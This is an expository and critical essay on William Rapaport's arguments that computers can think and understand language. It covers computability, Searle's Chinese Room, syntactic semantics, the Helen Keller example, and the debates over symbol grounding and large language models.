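# William Rapaport's case that computers can think and understand

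## Rapaport's claim that thinking can be computed

William J. Rapaport is a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Since the 1980s he has argued that a computer could think and could come to understand language by relating symbols to one another. *Publications of William J. Rapaport Arranged Topically* (2012) lists twenty pieces on machine understanding under one heading, the earliest from 1985. His recent essays discuss large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. He uses the term "cognition" to cover thinking, understanding, reasoning, language use, perceiving, learning and whatever else cognitive scientists study.

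### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a procedure for reaching a goal in a finite number of steps. The person or machine carrying it out must be able to perform each step and always determine which one comes next. An old example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which a person can follow correctly without knowing what a divisor is. The person divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.

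In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave the informal idea a precise form. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless paper tape, divided into squares, and a head that looks at one square at a time. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) describes a simple version in which each square holds a 0 or a 1. The program can only have the head print a symbol or move one square left or right, depending on what is in the current square. Other mathematicians' definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent to Turing's, and the common view is now that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm (the Church-Turing thesis).

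A function pairs each input with exactly one output. It is computable if some algorithm produces the right output for every input. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The famous example is the function in the Halting Problem, which takes any program and any input and returns whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, H, could compute this function. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program would stop on its own text, and does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

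Computability is a property of a function and doesn't specify how a particular machine or animal gets from input to output. Much of Rapaport's case depends on this.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument against thinking computers came from the philosopher John Searle in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book in English. Slips of paper come in through a slot, bearing a story in Chinese and some questions about it. The person looks up the shapes in the book, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes them back. A Chinese speaker outside finds every answer correct and concludes that whoever is inside understands Chinese. The person inside understands none of it. Searle later put the argument into premises:

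1. Programs are syntactic: they work on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle's rule book is, by stipulation, a complete algorithm for answering questions in Chinese, so he assumes that this piece of language use is computable. He denies that carrying out the computation amounts to understanding. In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* (2012), Rapaport rejected the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, arguing that relations among the right symbols can themselves amount to meaning.

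### Computable, even if brains do not compute

In the same paper, Rapaport proposes that the computational view of the mind should claim that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm (more likely a family of them) yields cognitive behaviour. The view is usually summarised as "cognition is computation", meaning that the brain is a kind of computer and thinks by running something like a program. Rapaport finds this interesting and possibly true, but stronger than necessary. On his version, how brains produce cognitive behaviour is a matter for neuroscience.

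The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has argued that spike trains, the sequences of electrical pulses in groups of neurons, are not strings of digits, so neurons do not compute with them in the usual sense. If he is right, human cognition is not computation, but it may still be computable, because the functions that neurons carry out could have algorithms that a different mechanism runs in a different medium.

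Rapaport compares thinking to flying. People first knew flying as something birds do. Engineers abstracted from feathers and muscle and built aeroplanes, and the word "fly" now covers both. Similarly, "computer" meant a person who did calculations until Turing's analysis of what such people do made it possible to build machines for the job. Rapaport suggests that "think" may also come to apply to machines.

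The comparison with flight supports the narrow point that cognition could be computable even if brains turned out not to compute, just as planes fly without feathers. It gives less support to the wider claim that computers could really think. People identify flying by its result, so anything that stays up and moves through the air flies. Searle disputes that understanding can be identified in the same way.

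The distinction also answers an objection from the philosopher James H. Fetzer, whose 2011 paper "Minds and Machines" Rapaport was replying to. Fetzer argues that most human thought, including dreams and daydreams, is not a procedure for reaching a solution in a finite number of steps. Rapaport partly agrees, but replies that a dream could be the output of an algorithm without being one itself, just as a program made of discrete steps can control a plotter that draws a continuous line. He also loosens the definition of an algorithm. A cash machine's program should never halt, and a good chess program sometimes loses, so the procedures behind cognition need not halt or always be right.

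### The argument

With the weaker thesis in place, the case runs like this:

1. Programs already do many of the things that make up cognition.
2. Nobody has given a generally accepted proof that some essential part of cognition is non-computable, of the kind Turing gave for the Halting Problem.
3. So there is no scientific reason to think that cognition will not turn out to be computable.
4. Whatever implements cognitive computations is itself cognitive.
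5. So a computer running the right programs would really think.

Rapaport's 2022 draft, his side of a planned debate book with Selmer Bringsjord, covers computability in eleven lines. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport 2025) treats the computability claim as a background assumption, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) restates it in a paragraph. The 2012 paper already contains the step from computing to thinking.

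It is hard to dispute that programs do much of what used to require a mind. Rapaport's examples range from the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in propositional logic, through vision, chess, Go and language, to programs that proved theorems human mathematicians had not managed to prove. The list dates from 2022 and would be longer now. The way to check whether a program does what a mind does is to compare its behaviour with a person's, as in the Turing test.

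The list's implications for the rest of cognition are less clear. Rapaport quotes Stuart Dreyfus's jibe that hoping for intelligent computers is like believing that a man climbing a tree is getting closer to the moon, and he accepts that AI has to show it is doing better than that. His colleague Stuart C. Shapiro holds that most aspects of cognition are "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can fully solve one without solving the others, which makes this harder to show. If so, programs that handle some language or some vision have solved only restricted versions of the problem, and counting whole aspects of cognition as done is too generous.

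### The missing disproof

Computability is a mathematical notion, so Rapaport holds that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove cognition non-computable. The closest candidate is an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Lucas reasoned that a computer is a formal system in physical form, so for every computer there is a true sentence it cannot prove. Since a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, he concluded that no computer is an adequate model of the mind. The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. In addition, a second computer could prove what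 the first cannot. Most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong, which is enough for Rapaport because his premise is only about what is generally accepted.

The premise holds up, but the absence of a disproof is not a proof, and Rapaport does not claim it is. It is strong evidence only if someone would probably have found a disproof if one existed, and Rapaport himself gives a reason to doubt that. "Cognition" is a vague word, and mathematicians prove things about exactly defined functions, so no mathematical argument could show that cognition as such is computable or that it is non-computable. Rapaport compares this to the Church-Turing thesis, which equates an informal notion with a formal one and so, on the usual view, has no formal proof. A critic would have to define one aspect of cognition exactly and then prove that it is non-computable, as Turing did for the halting problem. Nobody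 has done so, but few aspects of cognition are defined exactly enough for anyone to try.

The wording of the 2026 version also has a gap. It states that AI will fall short of complete success if and only if someone can show that an essential aspect of cognition is non-computable. But an aspect could be non-computable without anyone being able to show it, and programmers could fail indefinitely to implement a computable one. The argument is better read as one about the burden of proof. Researchers have a working hypothesis that keeps producing results, and nobody has given them a reason in principle to drop it. That is a good argument, but its conclusion is weaker than "thinking can be computed".

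Jobst Landgrebe, a computer scientist, and Barry Smith, a philosopher and colleague of Rapaport's at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that human-level intelligence is impossible to engineer, even in principle. Rapaport (2024) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and no mathematics can model complex systems well enough to do this, because averaging over time and space loses information about them and their next state depends on more than the last step or two.

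Rapaport's main reply is that this shows practical impossibility, not logical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith survey existing mathematics and find it inadequate, but they do not establish that there could be no other kind, which they would need to do to conclude that AI is impossible. Before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand planetary motion. Rapaport also points out a small oversight that he finds telling. Landgrebe and Smith list three types of logic that a Turing machine can handle but omit several others, including relevance logic, which features in some forty years of AI research at Smith's own university. Smith has compared the hope for new methods to a belief in perpetual motion machines. Rapaport answers that there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, but whether there are any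 against AI is what is in dispute.

Rapaport is right on the logic, but "someone may yet invent the mathematics" could answer almost any claim that a problem is too hard, and it gives no reason to expect the invention. His stronger reply is that AI may not need the emulation at all. The aim is to compute what minds do, somewhere within the range of human ability, and humans are not perfect predictors either. A self-driving car should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and it can pass that test without a mathematical proof of safety. Events have favoured him here too. Landgrebe and Smith held that machines would not master language because there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training material. By January 2026 Rapaport, who is no enthusiast for language models, could count a computer that talks with people and answers their questions among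 the goals AI has reached.

### Whether simulated thinking is thinking

Rapaport argues that if all of cognition turns out to be computable, anything that implements cognitive computations is, to that extent, cognitive. He calls this the "implementational implication." He doubts that the principle is special to computation. If cognition turned out to need differential equations, whatever implemented those equations would think.

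Fetzer denies this, arguing that programmers can bring machines ever closer to human performance without turning them into thinking things, because a simulation is not the real thing. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It replicates the other if it also works by similar processes, and emulates it if the two are also made of the same kind of stuff.

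Rapaport argues that some simulations of a thing are instances of it, and concedes that others aren't. A simulated hurricane doesn't get real people wet, though it could wet simulated people in the same simulation, and simulated digestion doesn't digest anything. But a simulated picture is a picture, which is why digital photography works, and a program that simulates adding 2 and 3 has added them. Computers actually parse sentences and prove theorems. These last examples are all informational processes, and Rapaport concludes that, in general, a computer simulation of cognition is cognition.

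The examples are good, but the conclusion follows only if cognition is like addition and not like digestion, and Fetzer and Searle both say it is not. Rapaport quotes the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, who says that a simulation of the relevant computations would be a functional replica of the mind *if* the mind is a computational entity. That condition sounds very much like "cognition is computation", the strong thesis that Rapaport had set aside as more than he needed. If brains do not compute, a brain and a computer may have nothing in common except the function from inputs to outputs. Retreating to the weaker thesis protects Rapaport from neuroscience, but it leaves him needing to explain why performing that function is enough for thinking.

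Rapaport does have an answer for people who think the material matters. Searle holds that only something with the causal powers of a brain can understand, and that a working model of a brain built out of beer cans, levers and windmills would not. He describes these powers as the ones that can produce perception, understanding, learning and so on. Rapaport points out that this amounts to saying that the powers that produce cognition are the powers that produce cognition. This criticism is fair, and it shows that Searle has not identified what the computer lacks, but the computer may still lack something.

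### Felt experience

Rapaport allows that phenomenal consciousness may be an exception to his claim that no accepted argument counts against computable cognition. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to see red or to be in pain, and philosophers call the individual feelings "qualia". Following the philosopher Ned Block, Rapaport distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, which he expects to be computable. Felt experience is harder because it is private, so no observer can check whether another person's red looks like their own, or whether another being feels anything at all. Even if qualia are computable, people may never be able to know that they are.

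Rapaport illustrates this with an example from Shapiro, in which a computer terminal has a pressure sensor and a chatty operating system. When a user hits the terminal, the sensor sends a signal to the processor, and the system becomes curt. When the user logs in the next day, it complains that the blow hurt. Rapaport thinks it is reasonable to infer that the computer was in pain. He leaves it to the reader to decide whether it *felt* pain, but suggests that the feeling might consist only in receiving the signal.

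If qualia turn out not to be computable, Rapaport's fallback is that they may belong to the way a particular body implements cognition and not be essential to cognition itself. His usage has shifted in that direction. In 2012 he included consciousness, emotion and sensation in cognition, but in January 2026 he excluded phenomenal consciousness "for now" from the vague family of terms he was discussing. This is a reasonable way to get on with the rest of the problem. But if defenders of his thesis can reclassify every stubborn case as "implementation", nothing could refute it, and Rapaport says openly that researchers might end up treating the hardest cases this way. Someone who believes that understanding a sentence partly consists in a felt grasp of its meaning will also think the exception is a large one, because it exempts part of understanding itself.

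## How relations among symbols could amount to understanding

Rapaport's answer to Searle is a theory of meaning he calls "syntactic semantics". In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), he accepted that understanding a language requires interpreting its words, but argued that this interpretation needs only the kind of symbol manipulation that computers can do.

Rapaport's theory uses "syntax" and "semantics" in wide senses taken from the philosopher Charles Morris. Syntax covers every relation among the members of a single set of symbols, not only grammatical ones. Semantics covers relations between two sets, typically symbols and the things they mean. For example, "lawyer" and "attorney" can replace each other in most English sentences, which is a syntactic fact but not a grammatical one. It is a semantic fact that both words refer to people who practise law.

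In 2012 Rapaport set the theory out as three principles: internalism, syntacticism and recursive understanding.

### Internalism and the pink ice cube

Rapaport gives several reasons for internalism, the view that a thinking being has direct access only to internal representatives of outside objects. Seeing takes time, including about a tenth of a second of processing in the brain, so people are always aware of an object as it was a moment ago. A person's two eyes receive different images of the same object, and the person can notice both, so what they are aware of cannot simply be the object. Some words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing outside the mind, so their meanings must be concepts, and Rapaport thinks it best to treat "horse" the same way.

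Rapaport's example is a pink ice cube, which he borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Light bounces off the cube into a person's eye, and the retina turns it into electrical and chemical signals that travel along the optic nerve to the visual cortex. Some neuron firings there accompany the experience of pink, and others the experience of a cube. Further firings accompany the thought "That's a pink ice cube", and the brain links them to the visual ones. Nothing in the brain is pink or cubic. Presumably much the same neurons fire when the person only imagines the cube.

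When a computer's camera is pointed at the cube, light enters the lens and the vision software builds a representation of the cube in the formal language the computer uses to store its knowledge. The computer also stores a representation of the thought "That's a pink ice cube" and links the two representations. Rapaport sees no significant difference between the person and the computer here. The real cube causes the representations in both, and both the person and a computer with a robot arm could pick it up. But neither can compare its representations with the cube directly.

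Philosophers have long disputed arguments of this kind. A critic can accept everything about retinas and delays and still say that people see the ice cube itself, by means of their neuron firings. But Rapaport needs only the more modest claim that any information an agent uses about the world is in internal form. That is hard to deny, and it is as true of a brain as of a computer. The comparison leaves aside felt experience, such as what pink looks like to a person.

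### Turning semantics into syntax

Syntacticism follows from internalism and the definitions. Let W be the words an agent knows and M its internal representatives of things. Grammar connects the words within W, and other relations connect representatives within M, such as those of ice and cold. Meaning is a third relation, R, which pairs members of W with members of M, such as the word "ice" with the representative of ice. R is semantic as long as W and M count as two sets. But both are in the same brain or computer memory, so they can also count as one set, W ∪ M. R then relates members of a single set, which makes it syntactic by definition. Computers work on relations among symbols, so they can work on R too.

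Dictionaries similarly explain English words by relating them to other English words. Another of Rapaport's examples comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who argues that people represent numbers in three ways: as spoken words, written numerals, and positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals meaning, yet all three are patterns in the same kind of neurons.

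The philosopher Jason Michael Ford objected that Searle and Rapaport used "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses, and that merging the two sets abandons the idea that syntactic relations hold regardless of what the symbols mean. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replied that merging the sets changes only the perspective. It adds no rules and leaves the relations among the words as they were.

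He is right, but his answer shows how little is achieved by merging symbols and their meanings into one set. Rapaport grants that from "God's perspective" even the relation between the word "gold" and the metal is syntactic, because both belong to the set of everything there is. If so, any semantic relation counts as syntactic from some point of view, and Searle could agree without changing his position. Rapaport's case depends mainly on internalism, which places meanings inside the system, where a program can use them. Searle can then ask whether a computer's internal representative of ice is what "ice" means to the computer, or just another symbol that needs a meaning of its own.

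Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The first is what a word refers to in the world, such as whatever gold really is. No agent has direct access to this, so a computer is no worse off than a person. The second is what a word means to a particular agent, which consists of its links to the agent's other concepts, including those that come from the senses. Philosophers call this sort of view conceptual-role semantics. Since people manage with the second kind of meaning, he argues, syntax must be enough for it. This argument puts the burden on Searle to say what more people have, but it does not show that they have nothing more.

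### Understanding one thing through another

People often understand one thing through something they already understand. A visitor understands a city through a map, and a reader can understand a distant country through sentences about it. But they also have to understand the map or the sentences, perhaps through a third thing, and so on. Rapaport says that to avoid an infinite regress, the chain has to end in a base case, a domain that someone understands through its own internal relations. In everyday terms, he describes this as getting used to the domain.

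Rapaport illustrates the process with Library of Congress catalogue numbers, which he had used only to find books, without ever studying the rules for them. Over time he worked out that the first letter gives the subject, a later letter is usually the author's initial and the last number is usually the year of publication. He understood the numbers better as he connected them with more of what he knew about books. Matching numbers to books takes some experience of actual books, but he counts his perceptions of the books as internal too.

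### Helen Keller and the well house

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese room*, used the American writer Helen Keller as an example of a real person in something like Searle's room. Keller, born in 1880, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six, and began spelling words into her hand with finger movements. Keller soon copied them, but she later wrote that she had not known she was spelling a word, "or even that words existed". Rapaport compares her copying to writing out Chinese characters by rule.

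Before this, Keller already had her own signs for "yes", "no", "come" and "go", and a more elaborate one for going to look for eggs. By 1 April, Sullivan counted 25 nouns and four verbs that Keller could spell, including four words she had asked for. Once, when a lesson on "card" reached the letters c-a, Keller stopped, made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch some cake. But she mixed up "mug" and "milk". Rapaport suggests that she may have linked each word to the whole event of drinking, without separating the mug from what was in it.

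On 5 April, Sullivan took Keller to the well house and pumped cold water over one of her hands while spelling "water" into the other. Keller stood still, then spelled the word several times and began asking for the names of things. Within a few hours she learned thirty new words. She and Sullivan both said she had discovered that everything has a name.

This is puzzling, because Keller had already been linking words to objects for a month. Rapaport argues that the link between "water" and water was of the same kind as the earlier ones, but that she now understood what kind of link it was. She had been using names without having the concept of a name. Once she had the concept, she could sort what was in her mind into words and the things they named, and ask for any missing name.

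He models the change in SNePS, a knowledge-representation and reasoning system used by his research group. SNePS stores information as a network of nodes joined by labelled arrows. The nodes stand for concepts, words and propositions. Cassie, the simulated agent that runs on SNePS, can have beliefs only about what the nodes stand for. The arrow labels help programmers read the network, but Cassie cannot refer to them.

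Before the well house, the model has a node for the stuff, a node for the word "water" and a proposition joining them, with one of its arrows labeled "name". Cassie can use the word to talk about the stuff, for instance by saying that water is wet. But she cannot say that "water" is its name, because no node stands for naming. After the well house, the model also has a node for the concept of a name and a proposition joining three nodes, which represents that the word "water" stands in the naming relation to the stuff. Cassie can now say that "water" is a name for water. A general rule extends this to every other word: if a thing has a name, then that name stands in the naming relation to it.

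The model clearly describes what Keller may have gained, and it shows that a program can represent the difference between using a name and knowing that it is a name. But Rapaport supplies the new node and the rule, so the model does not show a program making the discovery. He leaves getting Cassie to learn such rules for future research. The historical evidence is also thin. He relies on Sullivan's letters and on an autobiography that Keller wrote years later, and the two sources differ on whether Keller had confused "mug" with "milk" or with "water".

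Rapaport also uses the model against the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who held that only humans name things in the full sense. Terrace thought that a child who points and says "tree" just to share the thought is naming the tree, but that an ape that makes the sign for a banana to get one isn't naming the banana. Rapaport replies that programmers can build an intention to communicate into a program. His example is a program from his own group that works out the meanings of unfamiliar words and sometimes needs more information to settle on a definition. He says that if this need led the program to ask a question, the need would be a real desire for information. He sees no reason why a lack of feeling would make the desire less real, though critics who think desires have to be felt will not accept this.

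### Who understands in the Chinese Room

Rapaport replies that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong part of the Chinese Room. The person in the room acts as a computer's processor, which fetches instructions and carries them out. No one expects a processor to understand what it is doing. The rule book is a program, and a program by itself does nothing. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, with the processor running the program. Rapaport points out that the logician Hartley Rogers had described a similar box in 1959, with a man inside following written instructions to turn one number into another. Rogers presented the whole arrangement as the computer and the man as only one of its components.

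Searle answered replies of this kind by imagining that the person memorises the rule book and does all the work in their head. The person is then the whole system but still understands no Chinese. Rapaport holds that people cannot settle whether the system understands by consulting their own experience while acting as the machine. He compares this to sticking a pin into someone else, feeling nothing and concluding that the other person felt nothing either. This objection removes Searle's main evidence that the system doesn't understand, but Rapaport still needs his theory of meaning to provide evidence that it does.

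Rapaport also concedes that someone could argue that the room, taken literally, does not understand, because Searle's description leaves out any intention to communicate. Rapaport's reply is that Searle described the program incompletely. A full language program would include intentions, along with memory, planning, learning and the ability to revise beliefs.

In another of his replies to Searle, known as the Korean Room, a Korean professor who knows no English becomes an authority on Shakespeare by reading Korean translations. He understands Shakespeare without understanding English. Jahren (1990) defended Searle against this argument in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, objecting that Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only because they assume strong AI, Searle's term for the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

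Twenty years later Rapaport replied to Jahren's other points, in some cases persuasively. Jahren had asked how the person in the room could tell whether a Chinese expression was a name, a property or a class. Rapaport recalls asking a shop clerk in France whether the word for wallet was masculine or feminine. She had no idea what he meant but told him that people say "le portefeuille", which shows that speakers can follow distinctions they cannot state. Jahren also held that understanding a word means taking it to stand for something in the world. Rapaport answers that people and computers both do this indirectly, by linking the word to internal representatives and assuming that there is a world beyond them.

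Rapaport is less convincing in answering Jahren's charge that he assumes strong AI. He agrees that a system has a mind to the extent that its information processing is functionally equivalent to a mind's, by which he means that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He excludes extreme cases, such as a machine that looks up every reply in a giant table. But Searle disputes that such equivalence is enough for a mind, so Jahren's objection stands.

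### Whether Keller began with uninterpreted symbols

Ford's larger objection was to the comparison with Keller. Keller could feel the water while Sullivan spelled the word, but the person in Searle's room can never connect a Chinese character with any experience of the thing it stands for. Keller's experiences already meant something to her, so in Ford's view she was never in a Chinese Room.

Rapaport answers the first point by proposing that the person in the room receive signals from cameras and other sensors as well as text. Searle had considered a robot with such sensors and dismissed the signals as more symbols. Rapaport agrees that they are symbols but says that people get nothing better, since everything reaching the brain becomes neuron firings. He is also right that Searle had an odd picture of machine vision, in which the system prints a sentence saying that a car is coming, when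 a useful system would move out of the way. But adding sensors concedes a good deal to Ford, since Searle's original room had none.

Rapaport answers the second point by asking where Keller's experiences got their meaning. If they got it from earlier meaningful experiences, the same question applies to those. He sees two possible starting points: either some ideas are innate, or the first signals arrive without interpretation and become the background for interpreting later ones. In both cases, he says, the agent must understand this initial set through the relations within it.

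Rapaport may be right about this, but Keller's story is not evidence for it. By his own account, she sorted laundry and asked for cake before she understood what a word was, and her progress depended on already being familiar with the things she was learning to name. Her story shows how someone who understands part of the world can attach a language to it, but not how that earlier understanding began, which is what the base case is meant to explain.

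### Familiarity or understanding

The regress argument shows that some understanding must not depend on interpreting one thing through another. But that understanding might come from felt experience or bodily skill rather than from relations among symbols. Rapaport would say that experience and skill also take the form of internal states related to one another. A critic could accept this and still deny that the relations give those states their meaning.

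In *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down or Content All the Way Up*, Cem Bozşahin criticised the theory and its use of Keller, and Rapaport (2018) replied. Bozşahin objects that computers need primitives that are not syntactic. In an ordinary computer, the chain of instructions does end in hardware. The processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits work, without a further instruction explaining addition. In 2012 Rapaport had allowed that the base case may be related to a similar idea, that an instruction's meaning is what carrying it out accomplishes inside the computer.

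The base case is most plausible for subjects that consist largely of relations. Suppose someone has followed Euclid's method by rote and then learns that 6 is the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, and that dividing by it reduces 18/48 to 3/8. Once the person has learned enough facts like these and practiced using them, it is hard to say what they still fail to understand. Rapaport, drawing on work by Albert Goldfain, says the same of a computer that calculates common divisors and has a large enough network of information about mathematics. He thinks understanding grows with the network, so familiarity need not become understanding at any exact point.

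Ordinary words are harder, because different interpretations can fit the same relations. If a network recorded only that hot and cold are opposites and that each comes in degrees, someone could swap the two labels and every relation would still hold. Even a person thoroughly used to this network couldn't tell which word meant hot. In a footnote, Rapaport acknowledges the general problem that a learner might settle on an interpretation that fits all the data but isn't the intended one. He accepts this as long as the learner can correct the interpretation when new evidence arrives. The AI pioneer John McCarthy told him that a learner would eventually reach the right one. A larger network would rule out many wrong interpretations, and a temperature sensor would help distinguish hot from cold. But the sensor helps because heat and cold cause different signals, which is a relation between the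 symbols and something outside them.

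## Whether understanding needs contact with the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that all meaning ultimately depends on connections between symbols and the outside world, like the one a temperature sensor provides. Rapaport also thinks a system needs something from the world, but less than Harnad requires.

### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer itself, not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters that the learner has to look up. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though scholars who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by drawing on their first language and their experience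 of the world. Harnad thought that someone with no first language could not learn Chinese this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read.

Harnad's solution was to start with words that name things the senses can pick out. When someone looks at a horse, the visual system forms what he calls an iconic representation, a copy of the shape the horse casts on the retina. Comparing such copies is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to recognise something as a horse, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. Recognition requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever a person might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.

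Definitions can then give the remaining words their meaning. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes", and could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

Harnad calls both kinds of representation non-symbolic because their form depends on the object, while the form of the word "horse" is arbitrary. Rapaport uses "symbol" broadly enough to cover the neuron firings that vision produces, so they disagree partly about terminology. Both want the senses to produce internal states that the system can link to names. But Harnad warns against treating the mind as a symbol processor that only needs a camera plugged into it, because he thinks cognition consists mostly of picking out the things that symbols refer to.

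### Harnad's robot test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed replacing Turing's written test with a "Total Turing Test". To pass, a robot would have to do everything people can do with real objects and other people, so well that nobody could tell it from a person. He thought this version was immune to the Chinese Room argument. The person in the room can do all of a computer's symbol manipulation by hand, but nobody can turn light into signals by following rules for symbols, because that is a physical process.

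Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass even the written test without the abilities of a robot. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it knew them only from hearsay. Large language models have made this much easier to imagine. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad wrote that nobody could honestly deny being surprised by what ChatGPT could do. By late 2025, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he accepted that language models pass the written test, but he called it cheating because they find patterns in an enormous body of text by people whose words are connected to the world.

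His claim about meaning could still be right, but it has become harder to test. In 1991 he could expect conversation to reveal that a machine had no senses. If it doesn't, the conversation is no longer evidence either way.

Harnad also now regards motor skills as critical. In 1990 he set them aside, assuming that his account of the senses would carry over to them. He now thinks the learner has to do things with the members of a category and find out from the results whether it sorted them correctly, as when an animal learns which mushrooms are safe to eat.

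Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a similar objection to language models in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They wrote that "You can't learn language from the radio" and compared learning from the radio to training models on text from the internet. They argued that models would also need perception, action and social interaction, though they thought simulated worlds might provide some of these.

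### What Rapaport requires

Rapaport says that for a computer to understand language, internal representatives of outside objects must enter it, but the objects themselves need not, just as they need not enter a brain. This is easy to misread as saying that a computer could understand language with no contact with the world at all. In 2012 he was willing to limit his argument to computers that have sensors and can act on their surroundings.

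Rapaport replies to the embodiment objection that an agent with a body still has to turn what it senses into some internal form, however noisy or incomplete, and work with that. His research group has built such agents for real and virtual surroundings. They show that an agent can have a body and still process symbols internally. An embodiment theorist can accept this and still say that the symbols get their meaning from what the body does.

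Rapaport is less definite about whether the system has to act. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he says that someone asked to fetch a block has to know what a block is and what one looks like, and be able to find one and pick it up. He suggests that understanding may not require this last ability, since people could judge over a video call whether an alien understood them, without either side handling anything. This shows that an observer can recognise understanding without seeing any physical action, but the alien might still have needed to act in order to come to understand. Later in the essay, Rapaport says that learning from real life would probably require an active, embodied agent.

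### What makes a representative stand for something

Externalist philosophers hold that what a word refers to depends partly on causes and history outside the speaker. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 by imagining a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have been in the same internal state whenever they said "water", yet would have been referring to different liquids.

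Rapaport can answer with his distinction between what a word refers to and what it means to a particular agent. The two people refer to different liquids, but both understand the word equally well. This reply is reasonable if the question is only about understanding.

However, Rapaport also says that understanding requires internal representatives *of* outside objects. Putnam's example suggests that nothing inside a system can determine which object an internal state represents. Part of what makes a state represent ice must be some connection with ice. In Rapaport's own example of the pink ice cube, the real cube causes the representation. Although the program uses only the internal state, that state represents an object because of something outside the program.

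The difference matters for an extreme case that Rapaport discusses, in which an agent's whole environment is a simulation inside itself that it falsely believes is real. He holds that this agent is in the same situation as any other, because every agent has to internalise its environment. An externalist would say that the agent's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees if the agent has never had any connection with them, even an indirect one.

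Putnam later illustrated the point with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the trail isn't a picture of him. In 2026, Rapaport compared the ant to a language model, and the person who sees Churchill in the sand to a judge in a Turing test, to show how much depends on the judge's interpretation. But the comparison leaves out the model's indirect causal connection to Churchill, which the ant lacks and which matters to externalists. The model's sentences about Churchill come from training on text by people who had met him or read about him.

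### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

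The octopus manages small talk well enough. But when the person on the other island writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend themselves with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between that form and something outside language.

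A current language model would generate plenty of text about the bear, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard so little. But a better answer wouldn't prove that the octopus understood, so Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on whether it answers well.

Rapaport gives two answers. The first is that people do learn meanings from text alone, since readers often work out an unfamiliar word's meaning from context. His research group has studied this for many years, and one of its examples is "brachet", an old word for a hunting hound. Suppose a reader meets the word in a tale about King Arthur. A white brachet runs into the hall beside a stag, so it is probably an animal. It bites the stag, and later it bays during a hunt. Since hounds bay and hunt, the reader concludes that a brachet is a kind of hound.

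The reasoning works because the reader already understands "bite", "bay", "hunt" and "hound", whereas the octopus doesn't understand any words. Even the passage Rapaport quotes in support says that readers reason this way using their "prior understanding" of the surrounding words.

Harnad makes the same point about definitions, which can teach a new word only to someone whose other words are already connected to the world. Studies of dictionaries suggest that a person might need to learn only about 1,000 words through direct experience and could learn the rest from definitions. So Rapaport is right that text can teach a great deal of meaning, but the "brachet" example doesn't show how the first words get their meaning. He could say they get it from their relations to one another, but that is the base case of his own theory, and the example provides no independent support for it.

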